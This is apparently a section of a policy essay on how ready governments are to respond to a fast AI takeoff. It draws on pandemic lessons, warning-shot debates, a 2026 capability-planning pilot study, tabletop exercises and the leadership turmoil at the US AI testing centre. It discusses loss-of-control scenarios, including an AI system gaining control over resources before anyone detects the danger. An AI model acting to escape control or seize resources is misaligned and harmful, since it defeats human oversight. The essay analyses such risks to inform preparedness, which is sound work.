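Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, reached a similar conclusion about slow takeoffs early in the pandemic. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) lists three supposed advantages of a slow takeoff: institutions can learn from experience, act on warning signs, and agree in time that there is a serious problem. The pandemic offered all three, but most institutions failed to use them. They did not adapt what they had learned from SARS to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to stock up on protective equipment and tests, but most did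 not. As late as March 2020, many people were comparing the disease to flu.

Most importantly for a takeoff, Krakovna expects that responding to AI in time, as with Covid-19, will mean acting before most people think it is necessary and risking the appearance of panic. Krakovna's reason is that people may keep dismissing each advance as not real AI until it is too late. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* similarly argues that several past warning shots failed because even experts disagreed about what was happening. Its author took ChatGPT as a warning only because of years spent working out what such a system would mean.

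A warning shot could even make matters worse, because a government frightened by what AI can do might decide to build more of it before its rivals do.

Covid-19 is only one example. Krakovna later became slightly more hopeful, noting that governments generally acted faster against the Omicron variant than against the original virus. But some repeated mistakes, such as banning travel after the variant was already spreading at home. In the discussion of Soares's essay, one critic argued that the response to a threat depends on factors such as whether officials already have options and whether the harm is sudden. Another reader, who had worked on British policy during the pandemic, said it had been easy to have an effect. A defender of Soares answered that AI is a harder problem than any government has solved, so a good plan should not depend on governments doing better than they ever have.

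Soares also chose a demanding test, since winning a permanent global ban on a kind of research is harder than ordering one company to stop a system for a few weeks. The US government did restrict its funding of the riskiest gain-of-function research in May 2025, but this came more than five years after the pandemic began, and the restriction fell far short of a global ban.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. In June, officials acted within a day because they had a legal power and had already discussed using it. But by early December, the much clearer warning shot in July had produced no new federal power to stop a model. Officials seem to act quickly on warnings mainly when they already have a power and a plan for using it. Lawmakers would have to provide both before a takeoff, because a legislature that needed five months to debate a bill would use up most of the time available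 to act.

### How ready governments are

In a RAND report, Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. Their main findings describe what governments would need but lack, and do not include an estimate of how quickly any particular government could respond.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues tried to be more systematic in an August 2026 pilot study, *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They listed 65 things a government might need to be able to do, such as containing computing power or organising joint action with other countries. They also assembled 28 crisis scenarios in four groups: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. They chose the scenarios to differ as much as possible and did not try to predict which was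 most likely.

The researchers asked three yes-or-no questions about each pair of capability and scenario. Would the capability help? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? They then scored how effective the capability would be and how much harm it might do to others.

The team has rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities so far, and judged that 12 of those 13 would generally need advance preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so one missing capability could make the whole response fail. Biological scenarios required fewer, and governments could handle them partly with existing institutions.

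An invented figure shows why needing 12 things at once is so demanding. If each had a 90% chance of working, and the chances were independent, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time:

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

The results are tentative, as Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge. They rated each capability themselves, at most twice, and many answers were informed guesses about things no government has ever done. They assumed a generally competent government and did not check which capabilities any real government has, nor did they say what should trigger a response. Their most practical recommendations, which would take few resources, are to choose a lead institution for each type of crisis beforehand and to check that officials already have working relationships with AI companies and allied regulators.

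Officials may also not understand the problem well enough to use such a plan. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises, in which participants talked through an invented crisis with elements of a loss of control. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the exercises revealed a gap in knowledge about what a loss of control could lead to. Two exercises are too few to show how common that gap is, and both took place before the incidents of 2026.

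The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is the obvious candidate to give an early warning in the United States. The centre, formerly CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent agency, NIST, describes it as industry's main government contact for AI testing. Leading companies let it evaluate their most capable models before release, but they do so voluntarily.

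The administration hired a director for the centre in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ABC News reported that by November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

It is also unclear who is in charge of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. Three of the centre's senior staff were to move to the White House and report to them. In an emergency, this could help warnings reach the President faster. Critics told ABC News that it could also let political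 officials soften findings that the industry disliked. A softened warning could delay the government's response by weeks in a six-month takeoff.
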